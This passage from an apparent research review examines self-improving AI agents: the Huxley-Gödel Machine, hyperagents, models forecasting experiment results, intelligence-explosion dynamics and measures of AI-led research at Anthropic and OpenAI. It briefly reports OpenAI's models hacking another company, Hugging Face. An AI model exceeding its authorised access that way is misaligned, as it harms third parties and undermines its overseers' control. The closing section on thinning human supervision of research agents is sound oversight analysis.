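Suppose that agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 24 and 21. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. A has the better score, but the estimate for its clade is 42%, compared with 52% for B's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually build on B. It makes a random draw for each agent, and the draws vary more when there are few test results, so an agent with little evidence can be chosen over one with a higher estimate.

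After the searches had ended, Wang and colleagues looked at how well each method's guide matched the best score that any of an agent's descendants had actually reached. They left the agent's own score out of this target. When they calculated the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate, they also left out the branch that contained the best descendant, since including it would have given away the answer. The correlations were as follows, with each prediction weighted by the number of tests behind it:

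| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Without the weights, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations change to 0.512 and 0.873. Its lead over SICA on SWE-bench Verified is then quite small, since SICA stays at 0.444. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has the highest correlation on both benchmarks with or without the weights, but the size of its lead depends heavily on whether they are used.

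The correlations for the other two methods may be low because skill at the benchmark differs from the ability to produce good descendants, or because the scores are too noisy to reveal a link. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 60 of them has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect link between ability and the quality of descendants would produce a correlation of only about 0.6. The observed correlations are lower than that, so noise is probably part of the explanation but may not be all of it. Noise affects the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate less because it pools the results of many agents.

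CMP also combines two reasons an agent may have good descendants, which matter separately for the argument about judgement. The agent may be good at choosing and making changes, or its code may have an obvious flaw that almost any editor would fix. This estimate relies mostly on hindsight, because a new agent has no descendants and the system has to build and test some before it can estimate how promising the agent was.

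The better guide led to somewhat better agents. With a budget of 800 tests per method, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks (34 of 60), compared with 53.3% (32) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% (30) for SICA. SICA broke down less than halfway through its budget. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as many processor hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot, partly because it ran tests and edits in parallel.

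A longer run raised an agent's score on the full set of 500 problems from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent also solved 40.1% of 207 problems from a related benchmark that were not in this set, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor. A leading agent designed by people solved 39.6% with the same language model, one problem fewer than the agent from the longer run.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests can be repeated without affecting one another, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. Under these assumptions, a perfect judge of changes would evaluate an agent not by its present score but by what it will lead to, which is hard for current systems to estimate.

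#### Better evidence for the same editor

An agent's edits can also improve without the agent becoming more skilled. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, note that earlier systems usually show an agent one failed attempt at a task and ask it to fix what went wrong. Their system sometimes shows the agent two attempts instead. Both may be its own attempts at different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness. Or one may be its own and the other another agent's attempt at the same task, which can reveal what the other agent did better.

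In a simple mathematical model of this process, the chance that an edit fixes a real fault is

s × (share of the suspected faults that are real)

where s is the chance that the agent succeeds in repairing a fault once it has found it. Suppose that a task depends on eight parts of an agent's code, one of which is broken. After one failure, all eight parts are suspects, so an agent that picks one at random has a one in eight chance of being right. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts with the first, the chance rises to one in two. The value of s, which represents the agent's skill at repairs, has not changed. If the two failures have different causes, however, the comparison could mislead the agent.

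Liu and colleagues report that their system raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much of an agent's apparent poor judgement may therefore come from having too little evidence about its own failures.

### Making the editing procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, but people wrote the procedure that uses an agent's test results to determine what it should change next. The agents cannot edit this procedure, but Zhang and colleagues built hyperagents that can. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. If the meta agent finds a better way to choose changes, it can write that method into its own code and use it from then on.

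Zhang and colleagues ran several versions for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that tells a simulated four-legged robot which movements to learn. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks that the agents had not seen:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
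|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, fully editable | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine did well at coding but made no progress on these tasks until people rewrote its procedure for choosing changes. Hyperagents, without that help, scored slightly higher than the adapted version, though the difference was not statistically significant.

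The scores of 0.0 make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent failed at paper review because it did not put its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues say this does not mean the underlying language model could not review papers. Coin tosses reported in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could have come from fixing the format, and the rest from better reviewing.

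#### Improvement@50

To measure skill at editing separately from skill at the task, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents, starting from a given one. With 50 attempts,

imp@50 = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the starting task agent

The researchers use separate validation tasks to choose the best agent, to avoid the winner's curse. Because the meta agent stays the same for all 50 attempts, the measure reflects how well it edits other agents and excludes any improvement in its own editing.

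They then moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. To find out which part of a hyperagent mattered, they also moved the two parts separately:

| Meta agent | Task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
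| Transferred | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. The transferred task agents, which had become good at reviewing papers and designing rewards, scored 0.0 at grading mathematics and were not much easier to improve. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had also become much better at the earlier tasks, but their imp@50 on mathematics grading was 0.0. These results are some of the best evidence that becoming better at a task is different from becoming better at making improvements, and that what agents learn about improving can be useful on other tasks.

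Like CMP, the rule Zhang and colleagues used to choose which hyperagents to transfer was based on an agent's descendants. They took the agents whose descendants had improved most, rather than those with the highest scores, and gave less weight to gains that came many generations later.

The original grader's score of 0.0 came from the same format problem, so a meta agent could gain a lot just by fixing it. The wide interval for the original meta agent with a transferred task agent, from 0.0 to 0.560, suggests that some runs got past the problem and others did not. Spotting such a fault takes some judgement, but much less than choosing between two memory designs that both work.

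Some of the hyperagents' additions show how their judgement may have improved. One wrote a program that recorded the scores of successive versions and calculated whether recent ones were better than older ones. Another kept notes on what it had learned. It once noted that a change to the paper reviewer had gone too far, because the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The next edit added clearer reasons to reject a paper. These tools helped the agents find out afterwards whether a change had worked, which they could take into account when proposing the next one.

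To test whether these gains build on each other, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents modify themselves freely for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. Those that had developed on the earlier tasks improved faster at first, but the scores they reached (0.640) were not statistically significantly different from those of hyperagents that started from scratch (0.610). When AIDE²'s improved agent was tested as an editor, it also made faster early gains but did not reach a better final score.

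Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, language models and evaluation methods stayed fixed, and the rule for choosing which agents to build on was also fixed in the main experiments. The agents could change how they proposed edits, but not the standard the system used to judge those edits.

### Predicting which changes will work

All these systems still have to test their changes. An agent that could predict which changes would help could avoid most of that testing by trying only its best ideas. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to score edits before running them. Their agent has a simple scaffold, made up of a system prompt and a loop that writes a program, tests it and retries once if it fails. At each step, a language model proposes eight edits to this scaffold, and a formula predicts which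 will work best.

The formula is a weighted sum of nine numbers: the success rate of the version being edited, and eight numbers that represent the text of the edit. It does not use the agent's own opinion. In each run, Darzi and colleagues chose the weights by testing 96 edits on 16 programming problems. On edits left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation in this range means the formula would pick the better of two edits about 56% to 62% of the time.

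Even this weak foresight seems to have been useful. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved after the first edit, averaged over 12 runs:

| Model and benchmark | Original scaffold | First edit proposed | Edit with the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
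| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 22.2 | 25.2 |

The first edit the model proposed made almost no difference on average. The edit predicted to do best scored one to three points higher than the original in all four cases. Any one of these gains might be luck, but it is less likely that all four are.

By the end of the search, the formula's advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing was small. It ranged from 0.1 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+ to 2.7 points with GPT-4o on Polyglot. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the difference was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The formula's predictions also required testing. Both methods had the same total budget, and between 66% and 72% of the formula's budget went to testing the 96 edits used to fit it.

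#### Language models as forecasters

A language model can read a proposed change and reason about it, so it might judge changes much better than a formula with nine numbers. An early study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would work better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already strong at mathematics and programming, but they did no better than random guessing, even when they could look up research papers.

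Wen and colleagues think models can do this task if researchers draw out the ability properly. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) provide some support for this in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained small models on pairs of ideas with known results, and these models forecast the winner as well as or better than leading models without this training. This again suggests that forecasting research results depends on more than general ability. Their tests covered only ideas about language processing, and they have not yet shown how much the forecasts help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

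More recent models seem to have much better foresight. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments, which had used more than 170,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Each experiment changed part of how a model is trained or run, such as its learning rate, data or architecture. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, read a description of the setup and the proposed change, then predicted the gain.

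Without records of past experiments, the model's predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the results across five kinds of experiment. When it could read records of other changes to the same setup, the correlation rose to 0.77. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the model would pick the better of two changes about 68% of the time without the records and about 79% with them. When it had to choose three of 16 changes to test, the records reduced the gap between its choice and the best change by 58% on average.

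Wang and colleagues then compared 13 language models on one setup. The models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the lowest correlation with records was higher than the highest without them. Extra reasoning made little difference. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest level increased its correlation to 0.89.

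These results weaken the strongest form of the sceptic's case, because at least one model can now predict the effects of many changes to AI systems far better than chance, without testing them first. But the results also support the view that skill at solving problems is not enough. The models gained most from knowing how similar changes had turned out, which someone had to find out by experiment.

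These forecasts differ from judgement about changes to oneself in two important ways. The model was predicting changes to other systems, many of them very small language models, rather than to its own weights or scaffold. Also, all the experiments in each setup started from the same version, whereas a self-modifying system changes its starting point every time it accepts an edit, so its old records would describe a somewhat different system.

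Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model records only from other setups. The average correlation across five setups rose from 0.63 to 0.73, a smaller but still useful gain. Records from a different system can also mislead. One proposed change used a variant of the Muon optimiser, which had usually helped elsewhere. A simple statistical method based on similar past experiments predicted an improvement, but this setup already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records, presumably because it could work out how the change would interact with the existing design.

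#### Engineering without research judgement

Forecasting the result of a well-defined experiment is easier than deciding which experiments would answer an open question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the harder skill in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and allowed them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work.

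The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers in their training data. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and authors may judge work harshly when it takes a different approach from their own. Still, the agents had plenty of technical skill, and it was not enough to answer the questions. Deciding how to redesign a general reasoning system is probably more like these open questions than like a benchmark with a known scoring rule.

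### What models know about their own abilities

To choose good changes, an agent also needs to know what it is bad at. Liu and van der Schaar cite mixed evidence on whether language models know this. In some studies, models could sort mathematics problems by the skills required and identify training tasks that would improve their abilities. In others, models could not reliably tell whether they could do a task, or were confused about which tools they had.

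An online essay, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, reviews several tests from 2025, including AbstentionBench, which measures whether models recognise when a question has no answer or leaves out necessary information. Models with extra training in reasoning often did worse than models without it. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a confident answer. If this result is typical, training that makes a model better at solving problems can make it worse at recognising problems it cannot solve.

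In Nelson and Narens's terms, a model that is uncertain of its answer but states it confidently has done some monitoring and failed to use it for control. The essay also describes research showing that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity can often predict whether the model's answer is correct. The model therefore contains information about its own accuracy that it does not fully use.

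Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared the written reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more time considering how to approach a problem and whether their approach was working. The models sometimes did this too, but often not when it would have helped, and they repeated checks they had already completed. Prompting them to use a more suitable way of thinking improved some results and harmed others almost as often.

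Most of these tests used models weaker than today's best, so the gap may be smaller now. The tests also mostly concern single problems. An agent might recognise that it cannot answer a particular question but not know which change to its code would help, just as students can know which words they have forgotten without knowing which study method works.

### Do self-improving agents need metacognition of their own?

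Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents will not keep improving across many kinds of task unless they take over more of the judgement that people now supply. They divide this judgement into three parts:

- Knowledge of one's own abilities, of what a task requires and of the available ways to learn.
- Planning what to learn and how to learn it.
- Evaluation of whether the learning is working and whether the plan should change.

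Metacognition is called "extrinsic" when people build it into a fixed procedure and "intrinsic" when the agent makes the decisions itself. For example, STaR, a 2022 system, trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer. People chose the tasks, the training method and the test of success, so its metacognition is mostly extrinsic. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and decides what to try next. It did better than a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum, but it could not change how it learned new skills.

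According to Liu and van der Schaar, a fixed procedure fails when an agent moves to a new kind of task that the procedure wasn't designed for, or when the agent becomes so capable that the procedure no longer suits it. As an example, they cite Song and colleagues (2024), who found that fixed self-improvement loops become less effective when an agent's ability to solve tasks outgrows its ability to evaluate its own answers. This directly challenges premise 5, because the agent gets better at its work but relatively worse at judging it.

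The experiments with hyperagents support the argument about new tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure was useful for coding but almost useless for paper review until people adapted it. Hyperagents developed their own procedures, which worked on both training tasks and carried over to a third. In Liu and van der Schaar's terms, the hyperagents took over much of the planning and some of the evaluation.

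There is much less evidence that agents can take over evaluation completely. The hyperagents tracked their scores, but people decided what the scores measured. The Huxley-Gödel Machine improved on earlier systems because people gave it a better rule for choosing agents, an example of extrinsic metacognition. When Stroganov let models write their own tests and decide what counted as better, most of the models did not reliably improve.

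The research on forecasting also suggests that it may not matter much whether the knowledge comes from the agent or from outside. Claude Opus 5 made better predictions when it could read the results of past experiments, even though other people had run those experiments and compiled the records. An agent would presumably benefit in the same way whether it or its developers kept such records.

Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent with full control of its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift from human values. They prefer that people and the agent share the work. For example, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or the agent could get more control as it proves trustworthy. They acknowledge that their argument is based on preliminary observations and that nobody has yet systematically compared the two kinds of metacognition.

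A fair comparison would keep the language model, the tasks and the budget the same and change only who decides how the agent should improve. The closest comparison so far is between hyperagents and the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each task. With five runs of each, neither did significantly better at reviewing papers or designing rewards. On those two tasks, the agents' own procedures for choosing changes were about as good as the ones people wrote.

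## What the quality of judgement means for speed

An agent that picks its changes badly can still improve if it tests enough of them and throws away the failures. It will take longer, and a simple model shows how much longer:

progress per day = tests per day × share of tested changes that help × average gain from each

Better judgement raises the second factor, and often the third too, because a good judge tries the most valuable changes first. The first factor depends on how long a test takes and how many tests the system can run at once.

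We can apply this to AIDE², which tested 99 proposals in 192 hours, or about 12.4 a day, and accepted seven of them (7.1%). Each accepted rewrite raised the agent's grade by 0.0107 on average. Multiplying the daily rate, the acceptance rate and the average gain shows that the grade rose by about 0.0094 a day.

If twice as many of its proposals had been good enough to accept, AIDE² would have waited about 14 hours for each success instead of 27. With perfect foresight, every proposal would have succeeded and the wait would have been two hours. In this model, poor foresight made AIDE² at most 14 times slower and did not stop it from improving. These figures treat accepted changes as helpful ones, which is only roughly right.

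Even crude foresight would save a lot of time. Suppose that 7% of an agent's ideas are good and that, before testing, it can discard 60% of the bad ones while losing only 20% of the good ones. About 13% of the ideas it tests will then be good, so at AIDE²'s pace it will succeed about once every 15 hours. It has to draft more than two ideas for every one it tests, which is worthwhile if drafting takes much less time than testing.

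An agent that can't predict which modifications will help can make up for it by testing many at once. If 7% of its ideas are good, a batch of 32 has a 90% chance of containing at least one. But it needs enough computing power to run all 32 tests, and it still needs good judgement about the results to tell the good idea from the ones that scored well by luck.

Misjudging the results is more serious, because a system that accepts too many harmful changes gets worse on average, and running more tests per day makes it get worse faster.

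### What the model leaves out

The model assumes good changes stay equally easy to find. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in its first six steps. The other five took 79 more steps, or about 31 hours per rewrite, and the last 14 steps produced none. Some of this slowdown was inevitable, because a higher record is harder to beat even if the proposals are as good as before. The rest may reflect the diminishing returns Thorstad describes.

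Testing also costs money, and Srikanth and colleagues write that evaluating a candidate costs far more than proposing one. They therefore used a stronger language model to write the proposals and a cheaper one to run the candidates. Because of the cost of testing, the factors in the formula are not independent. Testing each candidate on four times as many tasks halves the error due to luck, but on the same budget the system can test only a quarter as many candidates.

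Finally, the model leaves out the feedback that an intelligence explosion would need, where one improvement speeds up the next. AIDE² also had little of this feedback. Every candidate got the same budget, so a better agent produced better results for the same money but was no cheaper to test.

### The time around the loop

How fast such feedback could become depends on how long each round takes. In each round, an AI system helps to produce a better one, which then does the same in the next round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls the length of a round the "generation time".

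Many models of an intelligence explosion use an equation of this form:

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

Here A is the AI's capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, capability grows faster than that and becomes infinite at a particular date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Few if any forecasters think capability would really become infinite. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then stop fitting.

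But this equation treats improvement as continuous, while real systems improve in rounds. If every round takes at least an hour, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the gains are. A vertical asymptote requires rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which this would happen. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete within four years. If the times shrank more slowly, for example to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, their total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

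The size of the gains hardly matters for whether capability goes to infinity in a finite time. This can happen even if each round adds less than the one before, provided that the gains add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough. If the rounds don't shorten fast enough, it can't happen, even with enormous gains.

According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who have studied software feedback loops for Forethought, considered AI systems that shorten their own training. That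 training time would presumably also reach a minimum.

Once the generation time stops falling, growth depends on what each round adds. It is exponential if each round adds a fixed percentage and linear if each round adds a fixed amount. Either could be dangerously fast. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, we would get a decade of progress every year.

Testing could be what sets the minimum, although this is an inference from the mathematics and not a result of the paper. The table shows the average wait for one helpful change when a system runs its tests one after another:

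| Share of tested changes that help | Tests of 2 hours | Tests of 1 day | Tests of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 days | 100 days | 8 years |
| 7% | about 1 day | 14 days | 14 months |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 days | 2 months |
| 100% | 2 hours | 1 day | 1 month |

Running tests in parallel shortens the waits in the upper rows, but not below the waits in the bottom row if each change has to build on the last. A system whose tests take 30 days can complete only about 12 rounds a year, however well it chooses changes. Faster chips or smaller trial runs could shorten the tests, but some effects, such as those of a memory system on months of work, may be hard to observe quickly.

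The only way to remove this limit would be to predict the results accurately enough to skip the tests. Then a round would take only as long as the system needs to think and make the change. Choosing better candidates for testing would have made AIDE² at most 14 times faster, but predictions reliable enough to replace tests could bring a much larger speedup.

Current forecasts are not very reliable, and the best ones in the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues relied on records of past experiments. If a system accepted many changes without testing them, those records would gradually become outdated, and its mistakes could compound. It would probably have to keep running some tests for its predictions to stay accurate, which would again limit its speed.

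### When self-revision levels off

A fast loop can also run out of improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when this happens to coding agents that keep revising their work. If a quality score cannot exceed 1 and an agent starts at 0.6, its future gains cannot total more than 0.4, so it can gain 0.01 or more in at most 40 rounds. Gains must shrink towards zero if the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. They can stay the same size only if that set keeps growing, and even then they will shrink if each addition brings less than the last.

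The set of possible changes might grow even if nobody retrains the language model, because an agent can rewrite its scaffold. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation. The script could help it choose among the changes it already considers and also let it make changes that it previously had no way to check. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that an unchanged model eventually limits improvement, but the agent may improve in bursts before it reaches that limit.

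If an orchestrator always picks the best agent's answer, adding agents can help it reach the best agent's limit sooner but not go beyond it. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In tests with 30 agents from one model family, most agents failed each of 23 tasks out of 55, so a vote would have got those 23 wrong. If the same is true when agents judge changes, adding more copies of one model will not correct the mistakes they share.

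Some evidence suggests, but does not establish, that agents level off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and the gain per round shrank towards zero. But the remaining problems were also fewer and harder, which may explain the decline. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so it does not show that the agents had run out of reachable changes. They propose a better test but have not run it. It would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time and measure the gains.

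### Research taste in forecasts

People who forecast AI progress often call this judgement "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the speed model, good taste raises both the share of experiments that lead to an improvement and the size of the improvements. It matters most when computing power is scarce, because a researcher who cannot run more experiments can still choose better ones.

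The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, includes taste as a separate quantity in its model. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, progress can accelerate even with fixed computing power.

Other forecasts start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

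In forecasts about AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, L for the amount of research labour and δ for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is positive because ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research on a fixed supply of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

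Taste would be part of δ, which this equation treats as constant. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.9, values chosen only for illustration, the exponent is 0.7 and the percentage growth rate halves with every tenfold rise in efficiency. If each tenfold rise also brought better taste that made every researcher 2.5 times as productive, the exponent would be 1.1 and the growth rate would increase by about a quarter each time. The growth rate would stay constant if better taste doubled productivity with each tenfold rise, so a small difference in how much a forecaster expects taste to improve can change the prediction from slowdown to acceleration.

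Nobody can yet measure taste precisely enough to say which side of such a threshold we are on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lack of taste as one reason AI research might continue to depend on people, but leaves modelling it to future work. The paper describes the effect of AI capabilities on research effort as the hardest part of its model to measure.

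Some of the most direct evidence comes from *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. The best model chose better than the person 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that models have recently gained some judgement about research. But choosing the next step is easier than deciding which problems matter or when to abandon an approach, and according to the summary, people are still better at those decisions.

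### Is AI progress already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. This means that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

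Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points, so the last term is 6.5 on their scale.

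The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues gauge the size of the effect so far using a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Averaging 15% would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

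The true figure was probably below 9%, because labour is only one of the things research needs, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains. METR (2026) similarly concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR's first trial with programmers also suggests that people have this difficulty.

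However, an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. METR also criticised Anthropic's report for overlooking that AI research could speed up a lot before AI does all of it.

Even if the condition is met at first, it may later fail. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. Suppose two parts of a process use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part no longer needs any computing power, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. They call the result a "growth spurt",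 a period of rapid progress that stops when the part AI cannot improve becomes the limit. If AI is poor at judging changes that are hard to test, those changes could become the limit that ends such a spurt.

### Who chooses the goals and judges the results

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much research their models do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that AI doing more of the research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement, and that anyone who claims there is such a process should specify what people still do. To answer our question, we need to know whether people choose the goals and whether they judge the results.

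Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. "Leads" is the second-highest level and means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level, the AI would identify the problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached that level.

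People still give Claude its tasks and supervise the results, but Claude makes many of the decisions in between. The index does not measure how good those decisions are. The share could rise because Claude's judgement has improved or because staff have become more willing to delegate. Anthropic also produced the figure itself, from internal messages and other records, and its own models made the ratings.

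Supervision may also become less thorough as the number of agents grows. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases. These are safety checks, but they give an idea of how little of the agents' work people can examine directly.

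OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct it and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that, in OpenAI's own measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

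At Anthropic, judging changes already seems to limit the speed of some work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the main constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If review takes a fifth of the time on a project, doing everything else instantly makes the project at most five times as fast.

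Anthropic could go faster by letting Claude review more of the code, but then it would depend more on Claude's judgement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people control the direction. But a company under pressure to move faster may let its model review more code before anyone has shown that the model is good at it.

People can also interrupt the process for reasons unrelated to how well AI chooses its changes. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. She also describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' access to internal systems and data. These evaluators could check how often people overrule Claude's decisions and how often those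 people turn out to be right, which would be a better measure of Claude's judgement than the share of work it leads.

Whether self-improvement keeps compounding outside limited benchmarks is still an open question, according to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of research on language models.
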